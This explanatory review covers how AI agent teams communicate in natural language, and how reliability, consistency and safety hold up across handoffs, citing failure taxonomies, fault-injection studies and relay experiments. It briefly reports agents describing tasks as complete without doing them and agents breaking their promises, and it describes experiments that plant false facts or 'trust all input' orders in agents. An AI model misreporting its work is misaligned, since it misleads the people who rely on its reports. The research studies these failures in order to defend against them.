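# Reliability, consistency and safety when AI agents collaborate through natural language

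## How do AI agents work together through natural-language messages?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools, and reads and writes messages with little human direction. The language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By itself, it can only take in text (and often images) and produce text. Ordinary software around the model runs the search or command that the model's output specifies, then adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

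*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a large language model (LLM) agent receives a task as text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, observes the result, and repeats the cycle. An agent differs from a workflow because it is free to choose its next step. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses "workflow" for a pipeline whose steps a programmer has fixed in advance.

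An agent's context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including standing instructions, the task, earlier tool results and messages from other agents. The model can draw only on this context and what it learned in training.

An agent team, usually called a "multi-agent system" in the literature, is several agents working on one task and influencing each other through messages. A message is text that one agent generates and another receives in its prompt, as *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes.

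One reason to use a team of agents is that a single agent's context fills up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the research feature of its Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context, and report back. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents (models from 2025) beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Some of that gain probably comes from using more tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and on a separate web-browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

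### One task, four contexts

Suppose four AI agents share the job of writing a notice that tells a company's customers which of its three phone charger models they can keep using. The company's request includes a rule against clearing any model whose heat test is unfinished.

| Agent | What its context holds | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Role instructions; the company's request | An outline of the notice, a list of test results to find, and the rule |
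| Researcher | Role instructions; the planner's message; test records from a database | "A passed. C failed. B has passed 11 runs of 12, last one pending." |
| Writer | Role instructions; the planner's message; the researcher's message | A draft that clears A, warns against C and lists B as still in testing |
| Checker | Role instructions; both of those messages; the draft | The published notice, or an objection to the writer |

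The writer never sees the test records, and the checker never sees the company's request. If the planner had left the rule out of its message, no later agent could have applied it, however good its model. Each of these transfers is a handoff, the point where one agent passes unfinished work to another in a written record.

Commercial products work in much the same way. In Claude Code, a programming tool, a new member of an agent team starts with the project's standing instructions and tools, plus a prompt written by the lead agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not receive the lead's conversation history, so the lead has to include any information it needs from that history in the prompt or a later message.

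Some notation makes this easier to discuss. Write $c_i$ for the context that agent $i$ reads and $u_i$ for the output it produces. The model draws its output from a probability distribution that depends on the context:

$$u_i \sim p_i(\cdot \mid c_i)$$

We number the agents in the order of the table and write $s_i$ for agent $i$'s role instructions. The writer's context is then $c_3 = (s_3, u_1, u_2)$ and the checker's is $c_4 = (s_4, u_1, u_2, u_3)$. The researcher's output $u_2$ reaches the checker twice, once directly and once through the writer's draft, which is based on it. Agreement between the draft and the research is therefore only weak evidence that either is right. Because every draw depends on earlier draws, a slightly different plan can also change the output of every later agent.

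*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation and adds a schedule of which agents respond in which round and a rule that turns the responses into one decision, neither of which a list of contexts specifies. In its example of a hiring team, a résumé screener responds once, then an assistant and a hiring manager take turns, twice each, and the manager's last response is the decision. Another possible rule is a majority vote.

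### Who sends messages to whom

A team's topology is the pattern of connections between its agents. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order and each passes its result to the next. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) includes a typical software chain (design, code, review, test) with no coordinator and no return to earlier stages.

Papers use the word "chain" for two different designs, though. In the software example, each agent receives the previous agent's output, so $c_i = (s_i, u_{i-1})$ apart from the task itself. A series of handoffs of this kind is a relay. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agent $i$ reads the answers of every agent before it, so $c_i = (s_i, u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})$. This lets an agent recover a detail dropped two steps earlier, which it couldn't do with only the last message.

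In a star, a central agent called the orchestrator hands out subtasks to specialist agents and collects the results. The specialists never write to each other. Anthropic's research system uses this arrangement. It gives one agent a view of the whole job but also makes that agent a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which the security specialist finds a flaw that matters to the architecture specialist. The architecture specialist learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and passes the information on.

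In a full mesh, every agent can write to every other. A mesh of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)$ one-way links and a star has $2(n-1)$, so ten agents have 90 links in a mesh and 18 in a star. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the terms *centralized* and *decentralized*, which correspond roughly to star and mesh. In some teams, the agents don't message each other directly but all read and write a shared file or database, which then forms part of every $c_i$.

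Debate is a procedure that usually runs on a full mesh. In the two-round version in *Counterfactual Graph*, all the agents first answer the same question independently. Each then sees everyone else's answers and may revise its own. The most common final answer wins. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and counted a process as debate only if two or more agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. That definition excludes one-way feedback and dividing up the work, so the charger team is not debating, even though its checker can object. The review also found that researchers use fully connected groups, verbatim exchange and voting largely by convention, so most of what is known about debate comes from that one setup.

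### Why designers use text

Text works between models from different companies, even though those models have no internal representation in common. Proponents of text messages between self-driving cars make the same argument about vehicles from different manufacturers. Engineers can also send one model's internal numerical state directly into another, and *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods for doing so. These methods generally require access to the inner workings of both models, and architectures that match or have been aligned with each other. Customers who rent a closed model over the internet don't have that access.

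People can also read the messages, so they can use them as an audit log and to look for bugs. Liu, who otherwise argues for an alternative to text, calls this readability text's decisive advantage. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, want agents to move away from natural language altogether but acknowledge that it makes human supervision easier.

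Natural language also lets agents pass on information that the system's designers didn't anticipate and so didn't provide a field for. For example, the researcher in the charger team might find that a test report carries tomorrow's date, and write that someone should call the laboratory before trusting it.

Communicating in natural language takes extra computation, since the sender has to generate every message and the receiver has to process it again. Liu argues that it also loses information, because one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it occupies more than 40,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sharing internal states directly, since 40,000 bits is the state's storage size, not the amount of useful information in it, and a message can run to thousands of tokens. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a short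 message may well leave out how sure the sender was and what else it considered.

### What text lacks

Ordinary programs usually communicate through a typed interface, which fixes in advance what each message may contain. The charger company's website might accept a command with two fields, a model and a status, where the status has to be "safe", "unsafe" or "in testing". If a program sends "probably fine" as the status, the website rejects the command without acting on it.

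When agents exchange messages in natural language, nothing automatically rejects a malformed message. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that the designer of an agent team can't assume a message will arrive in the expected form, only that something close to it will arrive most of the time. The paper adds that meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any one step, a failure with no counterpart in the classical theory of communicating programs.

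A well-formed instruction can still be read in more than one way. Early versions of Anthropic's research system let the lead agent send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains, though all three had followed a possible reading of the instruction.

A natural-language message can also leave the receiver unsure how to take it. "Model B should be fine to include" could be a finding from the test records, a guess, a request for the writer's opinion or an order to put B in the notice. Older languages for software agents labelled the type of each message explicitly. KQML, from the early 1990s, gave each message an operation such as *ask* or *tell*, and its successor ACL added a formal structure with fields for sender, receiver and content. A receiving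 program could tell a question from an assertion without interpreting prose. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025) says that agent communication has since given up strict formal semantics for flexibility, which has made it more ambiguous.

Current systems add some structure to natural-language messages. Sander and colleagues examined nine open-source protocols and found that all the agent-to-agent ones allow text and structured data side by side. Claude Code checks that each entry in an agent's mailbox has the right format, though the body of the message is still prose. It also tells the receiving agent that the message came from another agent and not from the user.

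Restricting message fields to set data types doesn't catch every error. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", after which a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000. A field that accepts only whole numbers would have accepted 105,000. Text messages also carry no guarantee that what they report has happened. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Cemri and colleagues on agents that described a task as complete without carrying out the required action.

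### Reliability, consistency and safety

Reliability here means how often the team succeeds, so a team that does the task correctly in 9 runs out of 10 has a reliability of 0.9. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this success rate "accuracy" and uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the world or keep a memory.

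Consistency has three senses, and it pays to ask which one an author means.

- A team is consistent across runs if it behaves the same way each time it starts from the same point.
- Its agents are consistent with each other if they hold the same view of the task and the facts.
- A message is consistent with the world if what it states is true and what it reports as done has been done.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent single agents were across runs. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it, but outcomes still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and changing server load. Every model had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

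Safety means avoiding harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues score it by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a grave one. They score the consistency of outcomes on a single task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. This score is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed.

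The charger team could do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Suppose the team does the job ten times, model B's test is still unfinished, and telling customers that B is safe counts as a grave violation.

| What happens in ten runs | Reliability | Consistency of outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database wrongly lists B as passed, and all ten notices clear it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
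| The checker objects to every draft, and no notice appears | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine notices are right, and one clears B | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

When the database is wrong, the four agents still agree completely with one another, but their notice doesn't match the facts. The team that never publishes gets the best possible safety score on this measure but is useless. The team with one bad notice in ten has respectable scores on every measure. This is roughly why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average, since a mean hides the rare run that causes serious harm.

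That bad run could also have happened without any agent misbehaving. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The researcher may have accurately reported that B had passed every run so far. The writer then put that into plain English for customers, and the checker confirmed that the draft agreed with the research.

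## How often does communication cause agent teams to fail?

Reid and colleagues' report for the Gradient Institute, which contains the misread chart described above, lists six ways for a team of agents to fail. Errors can cascade from one agent to the next. Agents can misunderstand each other's messages, conform to each other, misjudge what the others know, or pursue conflicting goals. Agents that run on the same model can also share its blind spots.

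The chart example combines elements of the first two. One model made the tenfold misreading, but the forecasting agent accurately reported what it had read, and the purchasing agent had only that message to rely on. Whether communication caused the failure depends on whether you attribute it to the misreading or to the handoff that hid it.

Researchers have tried to separate such causes by labelling the logs of failed runs, by planting a known fault and observing its effects, and by looking for the one step that, done differently, would have prevented the failure. Each method produces percentages that measure something different.

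### Labelling what went wrong

The best-known count comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), who collected more than 1,600 traces (full logs of a team's messages and actions) from seven popular agent-team frameworks. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2023 to early 2025. Six annotators used a smaller set of traces to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues, such as repeating finished steps, made up 44% of the recorded failures, misalignment between agents 32%, and poor checking of results 24%.

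It's tempting to read the 32% as the share of failures due to communication, but the modes in that category suggest something lower.

| Mode counted as misalignment between agents | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The team drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
| An agent doesn't ask about something unclear | 6.8% |
| The conversation restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
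| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 0.85% |

A single agent can produce the largest item on its own, by planning one thing and doing another. Unasked questions, ignored input and withheld information come to just under 10%. That narrower count probably misses some cases, because a bad message can also cause failures in the other two categories. For example, MAST classifies violating the task's requirements as a design issue, but the agent may never have received those requirements, as could happen to the writer in the charger team.

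The labels are also less certain than they look. The human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but on only 15 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest, and its agreement with the humans was 0.77. The categories changed too. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories, and in April 2025 Cemri and colleagues put misalignment at 37%.

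*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the failure modes in MAST (step repetition, conversation resets and loss of conversation history) require a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. These account for about a fifth of the failures in MAST, so a team with separate contexts would have a different mix of failures even if its agents were no better at communicating.

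An error that an annotator labels may not be the reason the team failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models working as diagnostic agents. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, appeared in 66% of the failed runs with Gemini-3-Flash and 14% of the successful ones. With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also applies MAST's labels to newer open models. Neither paper repeats the original count across the seven frameworks, so the 32% figure still describes older models.

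Changing a team and running it again gives better evidence of what causes failures. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, on 32 small programming projects. The original version succeeded on 8 of them (25.0%). New role instructions that let only senior agents end a discussion raised this to 11 (34.4%). A new workflow that looped until the agent playing chief technology officer approved the result raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few projects, chance could explain a good part of the gain. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark where ChatDev already solved 89.6% of the problems, the same changes added less than two percentage points.

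In the blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that misalignment is the hardest of the three categories to fix, because better prompts can repair a vague role description but can't give an agent an accurate picture of what its partners need to know. The ChatDev result is compatible with this, since the structural change worked best, but the changes didn't target misalignment alone.

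### Planting a fault

If an experimenter runs the same tasks with and without a deliberate fault, the fault is the likeliest explanation for any large difference in success. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault in three teams, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Their robustness score for a fault $f$ is

$$RS_f = \frac{N_{f,\text{success}}}{T_{\text{base}}}$$

where $T_{\text{base}}$ is the number of tasks that the team solves without any fault and $N_{f,\text{success}}$ is the number it solves with the fault in place. They ran each task once per condition. Because agent teams vary from run to run anyway, some of the tasks lost under a fault might have failed on a second try without it.

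MetaGPT, which writes code through a fixed sequence of roles, had these scores:

| Planted fault | Part of the system it changes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| An order to trust all input from another agent | Standing instructions | 0% |
| A contradictory or vague request | The user's task | At most 13.7% |
| Two conflicting roles for one agent | Standing instructions | 24–32% |
| False facts in an agent's output | Message content | 23% with DeepSeek-V3, 45% with GPT-5 |
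| Duplicate, looping or misdirected messages | Message delivery | Over 93% |

Jia and colleagues classify false facts as faults inside a single agent and everything else in this table as faults between agents. For studying the effects of communication, that is nearly backwards. A corrupted role prompt isn't a message from another agent, but the experimenters' software introduces the false facts by intercepting one agent's output and rewriting it before the recipient reads it.

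Faults that altered content did a lot of harm, while delivery faults did very little. However, the delivery result comes from MetaGPT alone, because the other two systems had no communication module to tamper with. MetaGPT's software also filters out duplicate messages without relying on a model.

A stronger model didn't always help. GPT-5 often caught false facts in MetaGPT by comparing them with the original task. But in Table-Critic, a team that answers questions about tables, the experimenters told the judge agent to trust every answer and then planted errors in the answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction and still solved only 6.3% of its tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 often disregarded it and still solved 70.6%.

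In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared how teams with different structures performed when one agent was faulty. In each of six systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, they either rewrote one agent's role description or inserted errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, by 10.5% in flat teams, whose agents all talk back and forth, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent sees several attempts at the same subtask. However, the paper's conclusion reports hierarchical drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which can't average to 5.5%. The ranking, which was the same for both models and both methods, is more reliable than the exact sizes.

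Some planted errors improved the result. In one case, a bug was inserted next to an existing one. A second agent noticed the inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. This suggests the team could have found the original bug but had no reason to look. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector agent that corrected messages in transit. A faulty coder had lowered the score of Self-collaboration, a three-agent programming chain, from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0%.

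Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of topologies in a newer study, *When Messages Go Wrong*. They tampered only with messages, in teams running DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

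The two studies disagree mostly because they use "flat" differently. In Huang and colleagues' flat teams, every agent talks to every other. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the agents form a chain, with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the final decision, so the evidence still arrives if the ordinary handoff fails. When Zhou and colleagues deleted messages earlier in the process, before the worker had any evidence to send, the flat team did no better than the others. In both studies, the teams that held up were those whose deciding agent had a second source of information.

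Agents can also recover from lost information if they have a chance to fetch it again. In website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs that had lost a tool result partway through. In 82 of them, another table of results arrived later, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

They also found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures with complete detection records were silent, with no immediate sign of trouble. When the fault removed part of a message but left the rest readable, 76.2% of failures were silent, because a shortened message looks like any other. Deleting the final handoff altogether never produced a silent failure, since a missing message usually brings the work to a visible halt.

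Their definition of failure is strict, though. In one run on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The team's final answer was correct, but the run still counted as a failure because nothing in the message supported the answer. Judged by final answers alone, the overall failure rate would be somewhat below 80.2%.

### Finding the step that mattered

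When a team fails without outside help, nobody knows in advance where the fault lies. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition of the responsible step and built a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models can find it. Let $\tau$ be a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Write $\tau^{(i,t)}$ for the same run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$ and adjusts the later steps to match. The error is decisive if

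$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several errors qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest one, which in the chart example is the misreading. The purchasing agent could also have prevented the failure by questioning an order ten times the right size, but under this rule that omission isn't counted. A flaw in the team's design, such as a missing link between two specialists, is even harder to attribute to a numbered step.

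*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related objection that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame. For example, an out-of-date search result can lead to a plausible but wrong plan, which one agent carries out faithfully and another catches too late. The paper recommends ruling out a broken test or software environment before blaming any agent, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits more than one explanation.

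Human experts find the task hard too. Who&When contains 184 annotated failures from 127 agent teams. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labeling them, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their first-round labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion. The final labels therefore depend on how the experts read the logs and what they agreed a correction would have achieved.

Zhang and colleagues report that the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

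Those two scores come from different methods, both using GPT-4o. The first method gave the model the whole log at once and averaged below 9% on steps. The second gave it the log one step at a time. Random guessing would score about 21% on agents and 12% on steps, so the second method's step score is barely better than chance.

The methods did better in aggregate. All three that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure in Magentic-One, a hand-built team in the benchmark. An engineer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even if the methods are unreliable on any single run.

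These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Newer datasets are much larger. *Aegis* has 9,533 runs with a known faulty agent, and it avoids manual annotation by generating errors automatically. But the target hasn't changed much. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still defines it as the earliest step whose error causes the failure, so its results are also skewed toward faulting whichever agent came first.

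### Teams against single agents

Another approach is to give the same work to one agent and count how many failures disappear. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 programming tasks, each with two features to add to the same code. In the team condition, two agents each build one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and tests both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both.

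Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate for a single agent. The paper's abstract reports a smaller average loss of 30% across five models, some of which did badly even alone. Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four on a subset of 46 tasks.

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs with messaging switched off, and success didn't change significantly, so the result doesn't show that messages caused the loss. Messages did reduce the number of conflicting edits. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agents have to agree on more than who edits which lines. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

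The researchers read 50 failed runs closely to find out why talking had helped so little. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Only 26% were breakdowns in the exchange itself, such as a direct question that got no reply. The first group resembles MAST's "ignored other agent's input", which made up just 1.9% of the failures there. Part of that gap must come from the tasks. CooperBench's designers chose features that overlap, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of tasks, so ignoring a partner nearly always causes problems.

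The solo agent also has an advantage that has little to do with language. It can see all the code and run it as it works, whereas each member of a pair must rely on its partner's description of changes it can't inspect. The halved success rate reflects the effect of dividing closely connected work between isolated agents that can only talk.

Elsewhere, how teams compare with single agents depends on the task and on how much computation each side gets. *ToMAS* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that the simpler baseline generally wins when cost and computation are equal. Huang and colleagues found that teams without a planted fault beat single agents by about five points, though several agents exchanging messages use more computation than one agent answering alone. Anthropic's multi-agent research system did far better than a single agent, but it used many more tokens and divided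 its work into searches that could run separately.

### Can these percentages be read as a failure rate?

Suppose that a fault of type $f$ turns up in a share $q_f$ of a deployed team's runs and raises the probability of failure by $d_f$ when it does. If faults rarely coincide, communication faults then add roughly

$$\sum_f q_f \, d_f$$

to the team's failure rate. Experiments with planted faults estimate $d_f$. They can't estimate $q_f$, because the experimenters decide how often the fault occurs. A fault that ruins 80% of the runs it touches costs a team 0.8% of its runs if it occurs once in a hundred, and 16% if it occurs once in five.

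MAST's figures describe failures that arose naturally, but they are shares of all the failures recorded, and one run can contain several. For a team that fails in 10% of its runs, a misalignment share of 32% would suggest that misalignment contributes to failure in roughly 3% of runs. This estimate assumes that the team has the same mix of failures as seven research frameworks running older models, which is unlikely once engineers have spent months fixing its most common failures.

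A company could estimate $q_f$ from its own logs if it examined a sample of apparently successful runs as well as the reported failures. Otherwise it would miss many of the shortened messages that Zhou and colleagues found so hard to detect. First-hand accounts such as Anthropic's, in which two subagents duplicated each other's searches, show that such faults occur in real products but don't give a rate. Until companies publish such counts for deployed teams, the percentages are more useful for deciding what to protect first than for estimating a rate, and the experiments suggest protecting the content of handoffs first and their delivery second.

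## How much of a message survives being passed on?

In the experiments on planted faults, the researchers cut or corrupted the messages themselves. Agents also lose information without interference, but measurements of how much differ. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, found that accuracy on exam questions fell from 90.7% with one agent to 22.5% with a relay of five. Zeng (July 2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed lists of facts through six agents in a row, and with a capable model at least 97% of the facts arrived.

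Both results can be right, because the agents had different jobs. Zeng's agents copied facts already in the first message, while the first agent in the exam relay had to replace the question with something else. In the charger team, the researcher copies test results and the writer rewrites them. The handoff would be harder if a researcher had seen three odd temperature readings and had to pass the job to someone else before knowing whether they meant anything.

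### Copying known facts

Zeng used a program to generate short briefs for handing over a task. Each contained twelve invented facts, such as who owns a support ticket, which port a server should use and which operation is forbidden. The first agent rewrote the brief in an assigned format. Each later agent saw only the previous message and had to rewrite the complete handoff in the same format. After every handoff, a separate copy of the strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and software compared its answers with the original facts.

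There were five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word
- JSON, a common notation for structured data, with six fixed fields
- lines made up of a subject, a relation and an object
- lines pairing a label with a value

With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay model and 100 briefs, recall after six handoffs was at least 0.973 in every format. Prose with the precision instruction scored 1.000. JSON scored 0.998 and used about a third more tokens. The label-and-value lines scored lowest, but nearly all of their loss happened when the first agent converted the brief. Only free prose kept losing facts over successive handoffs, and its recall fell by just 0.4 percentage points.

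Real agents do other work while passing messages on, so Zeng also had each agent explain which part of the brief was most urgent before reissuing it. Adding the explanation used 24–53% more tokens and changed recall by less than two points. But this was a mild test because software removed the explanation before forwarding the message, so the next agent never had to separate the facts from the commentary.

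The weak relay model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 2024 model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. After six handoffs, its recall ranged from 0.612 for the subject-relation-object lines to 0.817 for prose with the precision instruction.

The weak model had trouble converting a brief into JSON, but lost little once the brief was in that format. Recall after the first handoff was only 0.800 with JSON, compared with 0.962 for prose written under instructions to be precise. Over the next five handoffs, JSON lost only 4.7 percentage points, while the instructed prose lost 14.5 and free prose lost 21.8. JSON rose from fourth place to second. If losses continued at the same rate, it would take the lead after nine or ten handoffs, which is more than Zeng tested.

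The label-and-value lines were also structured and started from a similar level (0.765), but they lost three times as much as JSON, so structure alone doesn't explain JSON's smaller loss. Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields gives each fact a stable place, but the model may simply have seen a lot of JSON in training. Only 1% of the weak model's JSON messages had invalid syntax, so a syntax check would have accepted nearly all the damaged ones.

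Zeng also tested whether the weak relay would correct a mistake. After the third handoff, the chain continued in two versions. In one, software replaced an owner's name with a plausible wrong one. Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83–100% of the altered chains, depending on the format, and the right name remained in 86–100% of the unaltered ones.

The agents therefore copied a false name about as faithfully as a true one. They couldn't have detected the error, because nothing else in the brief identified the owner. They might have caught an error that contradicted another fact, but Zeng didn't test one. The wrong name didn't detectably affect how well the agents passed on the other eleven facts, though for free prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

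### The instruction to be accurate

Zeng's agents were told to keep everything, and *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) shows how much such an instruction can matter. The paper audits 350 papers that use language models to simulate human groups, and reruns five of the simulations. One is a telephone game in which 15 agents pass a message down a line, each in its own words. The original prompt told them to pass it on "as accurately as possible".

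When the researchers deleted that instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. In a third version, they told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The difference between this version and the one with no instruction wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.079), which is weak evidence that the two behave alike. The researchers scored similarity of overall meaning, which can stay high even when a digit changes, so the results don't measure how many facts were lost.

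The audit treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw, because the simulation was supposed to show how messages change among people and the prompt partly influenced the result. For someone building an agent team, the same result is useful, since one sentence in a prompt slows the drift. Zeng's results support this, as prose with the precision instruction did better than free prose with both models.

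### The collapse to 22.5%

Ao and colleagues used 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A single agent running gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 90.7% correctly.

In the three-agent relay, the first agent read the question and wrote two or three paragraphs explaining it and identifying the relevant areas of knowledge. It was instructed not to answer. The second agent saw only this analysis and reasoned about the answer choices. The third saw only the second agent's message and picked a letter.

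Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, where random guessing would give 25%. Nearly three quarters of the total drop happened at the first handoff. The first agent's prompt didn't ask it to repeat the question or the four options, and an agent that didn't receive the options could only guess.

Zeng attributes collapses of this kind to relays that transform content. That explanation seems too generous to this relay, because its main problem was that it did not have to be given the information needed to answer.

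Ao and colleagues also tried a relay whose first agent sent four numbers, its probability for each option. On a subset of 50 questions, this version scored 75.2% and the prose relay 58.1%. They take this as evidence that a structured message preserves more of what matters. But an agent can't give sensible probabilities without trying to answer the question, and the first agent in the prose relay wasn't allowed to do that. Because the first agent's job changed along with the format, we can't tell how much the format contributed. A prose relay in which the first agent states its answer and its confidence would be a fairer comparison.

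The mathematics in the same paper helps to reconcile the collapse with Zeng's near-perfect copying. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $M_0$ the original information, and $M_1, \dots, M_L$ the messages in a relay, each written from the previous one alone. Suppose that whoever reads a message makes the best possible use of it, states a probability for each answer, and pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. If $V(M)$ is the expected penalty for a reader of $M$, then

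$$V(M_L) - V(M_0) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{\ell-1} \mid M_\ell)$$

Each term on the right measures the information about the answer that the earlier message contains and the later one lacks. No term can be negative, so passing a message along never adds information about the answer. A term is zero when the later message keeps everything relevant to the answer. Zeng's strong relay came close to this at every step, but in the exam relay the first term was very large.

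So the formula allows both results and doesn't predict any typical loss per handoff. It also describes ideal readers, whereas a real model may get more out of a message after another agent has thought about it. That extra thinking still can't recover an option that was left out of the message.

### Transforming a document

Agents often hand each other unfinished work that the next agent has to change. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage these changes do. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. For example, one instruction splits a ledger into a file for each expense category, and the other merges the files back in date order.

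Each edit runs in a new session where the model has only the documents and the instruction, so the document serves as the message in a relay. If every edit were perfect, each pair of edits would restore the original. Software written for each field compares the result with the original and ignores harmless changes. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply.

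| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |

The first three, which were leading models in early 2026, lost about a quarter of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues describe the typical errors as few but severe.

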